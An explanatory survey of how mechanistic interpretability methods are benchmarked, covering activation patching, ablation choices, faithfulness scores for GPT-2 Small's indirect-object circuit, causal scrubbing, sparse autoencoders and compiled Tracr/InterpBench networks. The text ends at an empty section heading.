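# Benchmarks for interpretability methods: circuit localisation, causal fidelity and misleading proxies such as sparsity

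## What interpretability methods claim and how interventions test the claim

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine and alter the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out how it arrives at its outputs. Their methods yield claims such as "these few parts of the network do the addition" or "this pattern of activity stands for the French language". A benchmark for comparing these methods is a fixed set of networks, tasks and scoring rules. The field adopted benchmarks late, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes its standards as still evolving and proposes a common framework for evaluation.

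### A transformer as a graph

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model used in much of the early work, each vector has 768 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers made up of attention heads and MLP blocks. An attention head moves information from one token's vector to another's, and an MLP block transforms the vector at a single token. Both read the current vector and add their output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named this running total the residual stream and described it as a communication channel, which carries information between layers but does no processing itself. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a raw score, called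 a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is that the token comes next.

Since each step is an addition, the input to any component *v* is a plain sum:

$$x_v = e + \sum_{u\ \text{before}\ v} o_u$$

Here *e* is the token's starting vector and *o_u* is the output of an earlier component *u*. A head in layer 9 therefore receives the output of a head in layer 2 directly, as one term of its sum, although six layers lie between them. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes this structure as a graph in which the components are nodes and an edge runs from each component to every later one. Removing a node changes the sum for all later components. Removing an edge changes only one term in the input of one component, and the rest of the network still receives the original.

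GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block, for a total of 156 components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) count 234 in Gemma 2 2B and 1,188 in Qwen3 4B. These counts depend on which units researchers choose as components. When Li and Subramani treated each MLP neuron as a node instead, their models had between 229,376 and 350,208 such nodes.

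### Two kinds of claim, and no answer key

GPT-2 Small, like a human reader, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) call this task indirect object identification. They tested the model on 100,000 such sentences and found that it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

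One kind of claim about this behaviour identifies a circuit, the subset of the network's nodes and edges that produces it. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 attention heads mainly produce it by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains. The other kind of claim is about a feature, and gives a meaning to something inside the network, for instance that a certain direction in the residual stream at the last word represents "the repeated name is John". Researchers can correctly identify a circuit without knowing what its parts represent, or a feature without knowing which components use it. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that uses the Mary-and-John sentence as one of its tasks, therefore scores the two kinds of claim on separate tracks.

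Researchers can score an image classifier against labelled photographs, but nobody has labelled the heads of GPT-2 Small. Its developers trained it to predict the next token and did not specify how it should do so internally. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the true circuit were known, one could compute precision (the share of proposed edges that belong to the circuit) and recall (the share of the circuit's edges that the method found). *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same lack of known answers for features. More work may not fill this gap, since Barez and colleagues list the relation between interpretation and truth among the field's open problems. Researchers can, however, change something inside the network and see whether the output changes as the claim predicts.

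### Activation patching

The standard experiment needs a second sentence, the counterfactual input, which differs from the original in the one respect under study. Take "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", for which the right answer is now "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay out the procedure as three runs of the network:

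1. Run it on the original sentence and save the output of every component.
2. Run it on the counterfactual sentence and record the logits.
3. Run it on the counterfactual sentence again, but overwrite one component's output with the value saved in step 1.

If the answer in the third run moves back towards "Mary", the overwritten component carries information that separates the two sentences. The usual measure of the movement is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over Wang and colleagues' sentences GPT-2 Small averages 3.56 in favour of the right name. To compare components, Zhang and Nanda rescale the effect:

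$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{counterfactual}}}{LD_{\text{original}} - LD_{\text{counterfactual}}}$$

As an invented example, suppose the difference is +4 on the original sentence and −4 on the counterfactual, and restoring one head raises the counterfactual difference to −2. That head's score is (−2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 0.25. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the original behaviour.

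Subtracting John's logit from Mary's cancels out the effect of any head that raises the score of every name equally, since such a head doesn't help the network choose between them. Logits also fit the additive structure of the network, whereas probabilities distort it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that a component adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. However, the network strongly favours "John" on the counterfactual sentence, so a patch that merely damages the network will lower John's logit, and the difference will look like a partial recovery of "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

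The choice of counterfactual matters at least as much as the choice of measure, because patching traces only what differs between the two sentences. A component that registers "a person's name comes next" behaves the same on both, so patching will never reveal it. The Mueller benchmark's circuit track uses a different change, replacing the second "John" with a third name: "When Mary and John went to the store, Bob gave an apple to". No name repeats in this version and no answer is correct, so the contrast isolates the effect of the repetition. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary" and measured logit difference, they detected only one of the three heads that copy the answer to the output. When they changed the other two names instead, almost all the variants of patching they tried found all three.

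Instead of writing a second sentence, some earlier work added random noise to the vectors of the key words. Zhang and Nanda give evidence that this disturbs more than it should. The three copying heads normally direct 0.58 of their attention to the right name. Under noise, they direct 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other, a pattern that neither ordinary sentence produces.

Patching can also work in the opposite direction, by inserting counterfactual values into the original sentence, and the two directions can disagree. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with two toy cases. If the answer depends on both head A *and* head B, restoring only one has no effect, while breaking either one destroys the answer. If A *or* B is enough, restoring either one recovers the answer, but breaking only one has no effect. GPT-2 Small contains something close to the "or" case. Wang and colleagues found backup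 heads that start copying the name only when the usual heads are knocked out, so knocking out components one at a time underestimates the importance of the usual heads.

### What to put in place of a removed component

To test a whole circuit, researchers remove, or ablate, everything outside it at once and check whether the behaviour survives. Later layers add up whatever they receive, so the output of each removed component has to be replaced with some other vector. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways this replacement can do harm. It deletes the information the component carried, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing, so that the network processes the sentence as if it were a different one or enters a state that never occurred in training.

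They then ablated the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small one at a time on the Mary-and-John task, using several kinds of replacement value. The third column below shows the damage from a learned constant as a share of the damage from each alternative, for the median component. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of components agrees with the ranking from paired counterfactual sentences.

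| Ablation | The component's output becomes | Learned constant's damage as a share of this | Rank correlation with paired counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | a vector of zeros | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | its average over the task's sentences | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | its value on a random other sentence | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Learned constant | one fixed vector, trained to do the least harm | 100% | 0.907 |
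| Paired counterfactual | its value on the matched sentence | 88.9% | 1 |

Zero ablation assumes that setting a component's output to zero turns it off. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary point: later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant background, and zeroing removes that background along with the information. Li and Janson estimate that spoofing accounts for about nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component. Zeroing can still give useful evidence. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) kept eight small components (single neurons and attention channels) at the position of a prediction in a GPT-2-sized model and zeroed all the others there, and the model still predicted the same token. Keeping eight random components instead never preserved the token in 115 predictions. A circuit that still works when everything else is zeroed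 has passed a demanding test, but a failure may be due to spoofing rather than to a component missing from the circuit.

Mean ablation removes information that varies between the reference sentences and keeps what is constant. The experimenter has to assume that the behaviour doesn't depend on anything constant across those sentences. This is false for sentences from the Mary-and-John task, because they all repeat a name and their average would still pass that information to the rest of the network. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

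Resampling from another input inserts a value that the network actually produces on some sentence. But that value carries its own content, such as the wrong name, and a random sentence may conflict with the words still in place. A closely matched counterfactual reduces this conflict, so many studies prefer it (some call that resampling too). However, someone must write matched sentences for each task, and many behaviours have no natural match. The matched sentence also shares most of its words with the original, so the "removed" component can still pass on useful information.

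Li and Janson give a short proof for their own proposal, the learned constant. Suppose the stand-in is random but independent of the sentence. Its expected damage is then an average of the damage that each fixed value would do, and the best fixed value cannot do more damage than that average. No other stand-in that ignores the sentence can therefore do less expected damage, and any extra damage from zeros, means or random resampling must be spoofing. This assumes that the most lenient test is the fair one. The constant is also trained on the task's own sentences, so it can supply whatever they have in common, including the repeated name.

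These choices can change a study's result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tests whether circuits work better on the band of inputs from which the researchers extracted them. With resampled values, they worked slightly better on that band in every model. With means, the advantage was not statistically significant in any model. With zeros, it disappeared, and in two models it reversed. The paper attributes the original advantage to the resampled values rather than to real specialisation. Researchers have no agreed protocol for these choices. Miller and colleagues compared the settings of seven well-known studies and found no two alike.

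### Sparse autoencoders

For a feature claim, the experimenter first needs a candidate feature to intervene on. Single neurons are poor candidates, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, on which a network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions. It can do so by giving each feature a direction and using only a few of them at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to recover those directions. Given an activation vector *x*, it computes

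$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\, d_j$$

The function *f* sets most entries of *z* to zero. Each *d_j* is a direction in a learned dictionary, and *z_j* is how strongly that direction is present. A latent is a dictionary entry together with its strength on each input. The dictionary has many more entries than the vector has dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 latents for Gemma 2 2B, 32 times the width of its residual stream. An SAE applied to the last word of the Mary-and-John sentence might rewrite the vector as a few dozen active latents, ideally including one that fires whenever a name has occurred twice.

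Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\right]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the SAE's reconstruction of it. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the latents' strengths, and *λ* sets its weight relative to the error. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of latents for every word, and if the penalty were the only term, it would switch them all off. Some newer designs drop the penalty and fix the number of active latents directly. Neither training objective includes a term for concepts or for the network's behaviour. The premise is that directions which reconstruct the vector well from few parts are the network's own features, but tests on artificial data have since given reason to doubt this.

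### The yardsticks in use

Without an answer key, researchers have settled on four substitutes. The most direct is to intervene on the network and observe its behaviour. For a circuit, they measure faithfulness, which is roughly the share of the full network's behaviour that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. For a feature, they swap in its value from another input and check that the output changes as the claimed meaning predicts.

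Mueller and colleagues instead trained a network to perform the Mary-and-John task using a circuit they had specified beforehand, then scored each method on how well it ranked that circuit's edges above all others. The score is exact, but it applies to a network built for the test, and ordinary training may produce messier networks.

Structural proxies take far less computation than interventions. They include the number of latents a sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses per token, its reconstruction error and the number of edges in a circuit. Because they all measure the structure of an explanation, a false explanation can score well.

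The remaining criterion is whether a method helps someone do a job better than they could without it. *Pando* (2026) uses models whose behaviour follows a known decision tree, and trains them to explain themselves faithfully, unfaithfully or not at all. It scores a method by how much better an investigator can predict the model's behaviour on new inputs with the method than by only questioning the model from outside. Without that comparison, a method could score well by finding information that an investigator could have got by asking the model.

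## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small: the first faithfulness scores

In 2024 Miller and colleagues called the circuit for the Mary-and-John task the most studied circuit in any language model. Wang and colleagues published the circuit in 2022 with scores on three criteria. Other researchers later measured it in other ways and got very different numbers.

### Working back from the answer

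Ordinarily, patching a head changes the input of everything downstream, so it doesn't show whether the head affects the answer directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to separate these effects. They ran GPT-2 Small on a sentence and replaced one head's output with its value on a version of the sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the direct route from that head to a chosen receiver, keeping the other heads on the way at their original values. If the logit difference dropped, that route carried something needed for the task.

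The first receiver was the final logits. Patching the routes from three heads in layers 9 and 10 caused a large drop, and patching those from two other heads caused a large rise. Wang and colleagues then looked for the heads that feed the first three, and worked back towards the start of the network. They found 26 heads in seven classes. The table gives their roles for the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to".

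| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Look back from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Produce the same signal by way of the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the last word and steer the name movers away from "John" |
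| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are ablated |

Each head matters only at certain words, so the circuit includes 1.1% of the model's pairs of head and word position. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because of the backup heads. They explained only attention and left the MLP blocks in place, although the model cannot do the task without the MLP blocks after the first layer.

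They also tested what the S-inhibition heads transmit by patching in their outputs from altered sentences. Outputs with the wrong position for the repeated name lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99. Outputs with the wrong name but the right position lowered it only to 1.77. When both were wrong, it fell to −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". The heads therefore mainly transmit the repeated name's position and, to a lesser degree, the name itself.

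### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let *F*(*C*) be the average logit difference when only the heads in circuit *C* work normally and every other head outputs its mean over the three-name sentences. *F*(*M*) is the same average for the full model. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness by the gap between the two:

$$|F(M) - F(C)| = |3.56 - 3.10| = 0.46$$

The gap is 13% of 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference. On a typical sentence, the full model makes the right name about 35 times (*e* to the power 3.56) as likely as the wrong one, and the circuit makes it about 22 times as likely.

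A much cruder circuit of 13 heads, which left out all the backup and negative name movers, scored better, with a gap of only 0.1. Anyone choosing between the two by faithfulness would have picked this one, despite its known omissions.

Completeness is meant to catch such omissions. When either of two mechanisms is enough to produce the answer, a circuit that lists only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if the experimenter now ablates that mechanism in both the circuit and the model, the circuit has nothing left, while the model still answers correctly by the other route. Wang and colleagues therefore required that for every subset *K* of the circuit's heads the following gap be small, where ∖ means "without":

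$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to try. Wang and colleagues tried ten random subsets and each class of heads as a whole, and found only small gaps. They then used a greedy search, adding one element to *K* at a time to make the gap as large as possible. It found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the published circuit is incomplete by its discoverers' hardest test. The 13-head circuit failed even on the random subsets and the classes, but the two circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search.

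Minimality asks whether every head in the circuit is needed. For each head *v*, the experimenter has to find some set *K* for which removing *v* as well makes a difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

All 26 heads passed, each with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. The test is lenient because the experimenter picks a different *K* for each head. A backup head that does little in normal operation can count as necessary once *K* contains the heads it backs up.

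Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model works by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They tested this by adding a sentence in the middle that mentions Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day". The model ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23% of these cases, compared with 0.7% without the added sentence. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. The researchers conceded that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

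### Causal scrubbing

The faithfulness test leaves the heads inside the circuit to compute as usual, so it checks which heads matter but not whether they do what the researchers believe. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from Redwood Research, where most of the circuit's discoverers worked, tests both at once. The researcher first writes the explanation as a small algorithm and matches each step to a component of the network. The test then replaces every activation with one from another input wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference.

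Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a draft of the same work, illustrate this with a network that reads three numbers. Under the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second is, and D combines A and B into "at least one of them is". The third number and a further component, C, are irrelevant. One round of the test goes as follows, with a few invented inputs added to theirs:

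1. Pick a random reference input, say (5, 6, 7), and start from the output, which depends on D.
2. D should be true for (5, 6, 7). Draw at random another input for which it should also be true, such as (8, 0, 4), and use that as the reference for D.
3. Go to the components that feed D. On (8, 0, 4), A's check is true and B's is false. A's value must therefore come from an input whose first number is greater than 3, such as (5, 1, 9), and B's from one whose second number is not, such as (2, 3, 6). C's value may come from any input.
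4. Repeat for whatever feeds A and B. A keeps the 5 as its first number, but its second and third numbers now come from an unrelated input.
5. Run the network on this patchwork and record its performance. Average over many rounds and compare with the unaltered network.

In the example, D still receives one true and one false check, so the output should be as correct as it was for (5, 6, 7). If performance drops, the network uses information that the hypothesis leaves out or describes wrongly.

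Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Two partial versions of the hypothesis recovered 88% and 84% of the transformer's performance, and the full version, which was more specific, recovered 72%. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, and a single round for the full version combined up to 51 inputs. A high percentage can still correspond to a poor loss, because 0% on this scale is the loss with randomly shuffled labels, which is very high for such a confident network. At 72% the loss was 1.22, worse than the 0.57 of a model that gives every string the same probability of being balanced.

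Redwood Research tested a standard account of induction heads, which predict "B" after "A B … A", in a two-layer network. The simple account recovered only 35% of performance. The team raised this to 86% by letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and by adding other routes for the information. The indirect-object circuit did worse. When only the direct interactions between its heads were preserved, the scrubbed model kept an average logit difference of 0.83, about 22% of the original, and the spread of the results was larger than this average.

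A high score does not establish that a hypothesis is true. Redwood Research points out that a network may have a rule of thumb together with components, such as the negative name movers, that suppress it where it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule does apply, these components only hurt performance. A hypothesis that ignores them overestimates the rule's contribution, which can hide the fact that it also leaves out components that help. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* also reports false hypotheses that pass because their errors cancel. Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data.

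In later comments on the post, one of its authors admitted not really knowing what scores such as 20% or 50% mean. The author also suggested that few researchers had taken up the method because it is a nuisance to implement and makes explanations look bad, "IMO because they actually are unimpressive". The results led the team to abandon interpretability research a few months later.

### One circuit, many scores

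Miller and colleagues kept to the simpler faithfulness test and varied its details. They reported the share of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers. Above 100%, the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does, and below 0% it favours the wrong one. The published figure of 87% came from ablating nodes, with mean values, and letting each head work only at the words where the circuit uses it. Changing these settings moved the score of the same circuit to over 100% in some combinations and below 0% in others:

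- Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. This is odd at first sight, since edge ablation also cuts the connections between circuit heads that the hypothesis doesn't list.
- Resampled values from the three-name sentences gave lower scores than means. The difference was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges.
- Ignoring word positions in the circuit, and ablating the other components at every word, lowered the score.
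- Computing the means over more three-name sentences raised it, as did putting the names in the order "John and Mary … John" instead of "Mary and John … John".

Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as edges at particular words, and Miller and colleagues argue that a test should match the specification. The test that does so gave a median faithfulness score well over 100%. By that measure, the circuit omits something that lowers the full model's performance on the task.

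The score depends even on the order of averaging. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences and then calculated the percentage, but one can also calculate a percentage for each sentence and average those. As an invented example, suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The averages are 2.25 and 2, which gives 89%. The separate percentages are 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data. Some single sentences scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own difference is close to zero. Scores for the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, so a good average partly reflects overshoots and undershoots that cancel out.

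A score that counts only the chosen answer hides this variation. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the indirect-object circuit with resampled values, and it gave the same answer as the full model on 99% of new sentences. They also show that the worse of two equally large circuits can have the higher faithfulness score.

Two further circuits showed similar sensitivity. One was found in Pythia 2.8B, a larger language model, for the task of naming an athlete's sport from three options. When everything is replaced by mean values, the model is right about a third of the time, which is chance. When everything is resampled, it is right 0% of the time, because the inserted values come from an athlete in a different sport and push the model towards that sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling. This does not refute the original work on the circuit,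 which aimed only to find where the model recalls the fact.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task. Their clearest example is a tiny network whose workings are known because a program called Tracr compiled it from code. At each position, the network outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge, from the input to an attention head, carries only the positions of the characters. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling the edge preserves the information and makes the edge look unnecessary, while zeroing it removes the information and makes the edge look essential. Whether the edge belongs to the true circuit depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task. An earlier study had scored three circuit-finding algorithms against the circuit defined by zeroing, although the algorithms used or approximated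 resampling, and none of them recovered it fully. All three scored perfectly against the circuit defined by resampling, once adapted to work on edges where necessary.

The choice of ablation for "Mary" likewise depends on the question. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the question includes how GPT-2 Small predicts that a name should come next, and mean ablation if it is only how the model predicts one name over the other. A faithfulness percentage therefore means little without the protocol that produced it, though their results don't make faithfulness arbitrary. Later the same year, Li and Janson proposed replacing activations with a learned constant, which yields smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier ablations but is still only one of several protocols.

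### Statistical tests of the circuit hypothesis

None of these percentages comes with a threshold for a good circuit. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced them with tests that a circuit either passes or fails. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit, and each starts from a null hypothesis, which the data may then contradict:

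- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other on a random input. Formally, |P(Δ > 0) − ½| < 0.1, where Δ is the circuit's score minus the model's. The circuit must therefore win between 40% and 60% of the time.
- Independence: once the circuit is ablated, the performance of what remains has no statistical relation to the performance of the full model.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit changes its score more than removing an irrelevant edge would. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those. An edge had to exceed 90% of them.

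They applied the tests to six published circuits. Two are in Tracr networks, one that reverses a sequence and the "x" counter. Two more, the induction circuit and a circuit that completes variable names in Python documentation, are in small transformers. The last two, the indirect-object circuit and the "greater than" circuit, are in GPT-2 Small. The "greater than" circuit makes the model continue "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

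| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversal | pass | pass | pass |
| Tracr, proportion of "x" | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater than | fail | fail | fail |

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outperforms the model, regardless of the margin. A circuit that falls 1% short of the model on every input therefore fails, while one with large errors in both directions can pass. Passing means only that the test did not reject the null hypothesis, which is more likely when a test has little statistical power. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often faulty circuits pass their equivalence and independence tests.

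Shi and colleagues checked the failures on minimality directly by removing edges from the circuits, least important first. Removing about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit, or about half from the greater-than circuit, changed faithfulness little. Wang and colleagues had found every head necessary, but they had tested heads rather than edges and had chosen a favourable *K* for each head.

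Two looser tests compare a circuit with random ones. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Ablating any of the four circuits found in trained models did more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. But when the ablated values were replaced with values from counterfactual sentences, ablating the indirect-object or greater-than circuit also did more damage than ablating the entire model. This did not happen when they were replaced with zeros. Shi and colleagues infer that the damage from removing a circuit is not sufficient evidence for judging it.

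### What later benchmarks adopted

For their 2025 benchmark, Mueller and colleagues kept the indirect-object task and generated 40,000 sentences for it, with a hidden test set that uses new names. Citing Miller and colleagues, they fixed the counterfactual for every sentence so that all methods are tested on the same version of the task. They kept the logit difference as the measure of behaviour, and scored faithfulness over many circuit sizes instead of testing minimality separately.

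Mueller and colleagues also separated two meanings of faithfulness that earlier studies had mixed together. Some researchers wanted the components that help the model do the task, so a score above 100%, which means the circuit outperforms the model, was a success. Others wanted every component that affects the answer, including the negative name movers, so they treated such a score as an error. The benchmark has a separate score for each meaning. Neither score includes the completeness test, which would require ablating the same heads in the circuit and in the model, so a method can do well on both and still miss a backup mechanism.

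## Tracr and InterpBench: networks built to contain a known circuit

Researchers can supply the missing ground truth by choosing a circuit and building a network that contains it. They can then check whether an interpretability method finds that circuit.

### From a program to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Miller and colleagues' "x" counter was compiled with Tracr. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond roughly to the parts of a transformer. An element-wise operation changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP block does. For each position, a select-aggregate operation picks which positions to read from and averages their values, as an attention head does.

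The "x" counter takes three lines:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks every "x" with a 1 and every other character with a 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions, and an average of ones and zeros is the share of ones. On the input "x a c x" the steps give:

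| Character | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark (is_x) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions selected | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| Output (frac_prevs) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr first traces the program into a graph and determines which values each variable can take. It turns the first line into an MLP block that acts as a lookup table, and the other two into one attention head that spreads its attention evenly over the selected positions. It then assigns both to layers, reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable, and writes out the weights. The "x" counter's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input (characters, positions and a constant), one holds the mark and one holds the output.

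The program specifies the correct circuit. The characters feed the MLP block, the MLP block feeds the head, and the head writes the output. The head also reads the positions, and Miller and colleagues found that whether this edge is in the circuit depends on the ablation.

### Why compiled weights are unlike trained ones

Most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero. Each variable keeps its own dimensions from the first layer to the last, so there is no superposition, and anyone can read a variable's value directly from the residual stream. RASP also can't express the small adjustments language models make to token probabilities. Lindner and colleagues warn that an interpretability method might exploit these simplifications, and they regard tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". A method might also depend on something that only trained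 networks have, and would then fail on compiled networks even if it worked well on trained ones.

The Tracr paper tries to make its networks more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with all other weights frozen. The "x" counter did its task about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A network that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs no longer matched those of the original (their cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 would be a match in direction). The compiled version had stored each number's destination as a set of on/off entries, while the compressed version seemed to store it as a single quantity. The known circuit therefore no longer described exactly how the compressed network sorted the numbers.

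### Training a network to follow the circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained a new transformer to work the same way internally as the compiled network. They paired each MLP block of the compiled network with the MLP block in the same layer of the new one, and each attention head with a randomly chosen head in the same layer. The new networks have up to four heads per layer, while compiled ones usually have one or two, so some heads are left outside the circuit.

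Each training step uses two inputs, a base *b* and a source *s*. Write *H* for the compiled network, *N* for the new one and *y* for the correct output on *b*. The subscript *V*←*s* means that component *V* takes the value it has on *s*, while everything else runs on *b*. The objective has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = \text{Loss}\big(H_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\; N_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

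$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \text{Loss}\big(y,\; N_{U \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}} = \text{Loss}\big(y,\; N(b)\big)$$

*V* is a component of the compiled network, Π(*V*) is its counterpart in the new network, and *U* is a component of the new network with no counterpart. The loss is cross-entropy when the task's outputs are categories and squared error when they are numbers.

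The matching term makes a swap have the same effect in both networks. Suppose the base is "x a c x" and the source is "a a x x". Replacing the MLP block's output on the base with its output on the source changes the marks from 1, 0, 0, 1 to 0, 0, 1, 1. The compiled network then outputs 0, 0, 1/3, 1/2 instead of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The new network incurs a loss unless the same swap in its own MLP block produces that output, which pushes the block to carry the marks.

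Earlier work had already trained networks with this term, but it includes no swaps in components outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a network that should compute 3*x* + 2 and has three nodes, only one of them in the circuit. The circuit node might output 3*x* + 2 while the other two output *x* and −*x*. The last two cancel, so the network passes every matching test, yet a swap in either of the extra nodes would change the answer.

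The strictness term closes this gap by swapping the value of a component outside the circuit and penalising any departure from the correct answer, so that the component cannot transmit anything that varies with the input and affects the output. The behaviour term trains the network on the task as usual, without any swap, which keeps it from fitting the other two terms at the expense of the task.

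This training still leaves two problems. A component outside the circuit can contribute a constant, since a swap between inputs doesn't change it. And if training swaps only one outside component at a time, a second one can learn to compensate, much as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 Small. For the networks they added later, Gupta and colleagues therefore selected each outside component with 50% probability and swapped all the selected ones at once.

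### How good is the answer key?

The 16 networks in the original evaluation passed both kinds of swap test on all validation inputs. In most of them, swapping any one component outside the circuit changed the output in at most 1% of cases, and the highest rate in any network was 9%. When Gupta and colleagues trained networks without the strictness term, these components often had large effects.

Replacing all the components outside the circuit with their means at once is a harder test. The 14 classification networks kept between 63% and 100% accuracy. The "x" counter fell to 0%, because a numerical output counts as wrong if it is off by 0.05 or more, though about 84% of its outputs stayed within 0.25. Gupta and colleagues point out that such a large intervention can push a network into states it never otherwise enters. These 16 networks also come from the earlier version of the training,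 which swapped outside components one at a time, so their circuits are well established for single swaps but less so for the joint ablation that a faithfulness score uses.

The weights of the new "x" counter are distributed much more like those of an ordinarily trained network than the compiled version's weights are. The KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, is 0.16 for the new network and 6.87 for the compiled one. This is fairly weak evidence of realism, since two networks can have similar weight distributions and be organised quite differently.

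The full collection has 86 networks. The main 16 cover two numerical tasks (the "x" counter and a running balance of open and closed parentheses) and 14 classification tasks, such as removing repeated tokens, flagging spam keywords and reversing words. Many of the 69 added later apply one function to each number in a list, such as doubling it or taking its sine.

The tasks are less varied than their number suggests. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) examined the 84 networks they counted as coming from RASP programs. They excluded 48 because their circuits were identical to those of eight others, and one more because the released network was defective. The training method is also unreliable. When Tan and colleagues applied it to 30 further programs, 21 of the resulting networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour.

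### Scoring a method against known edges

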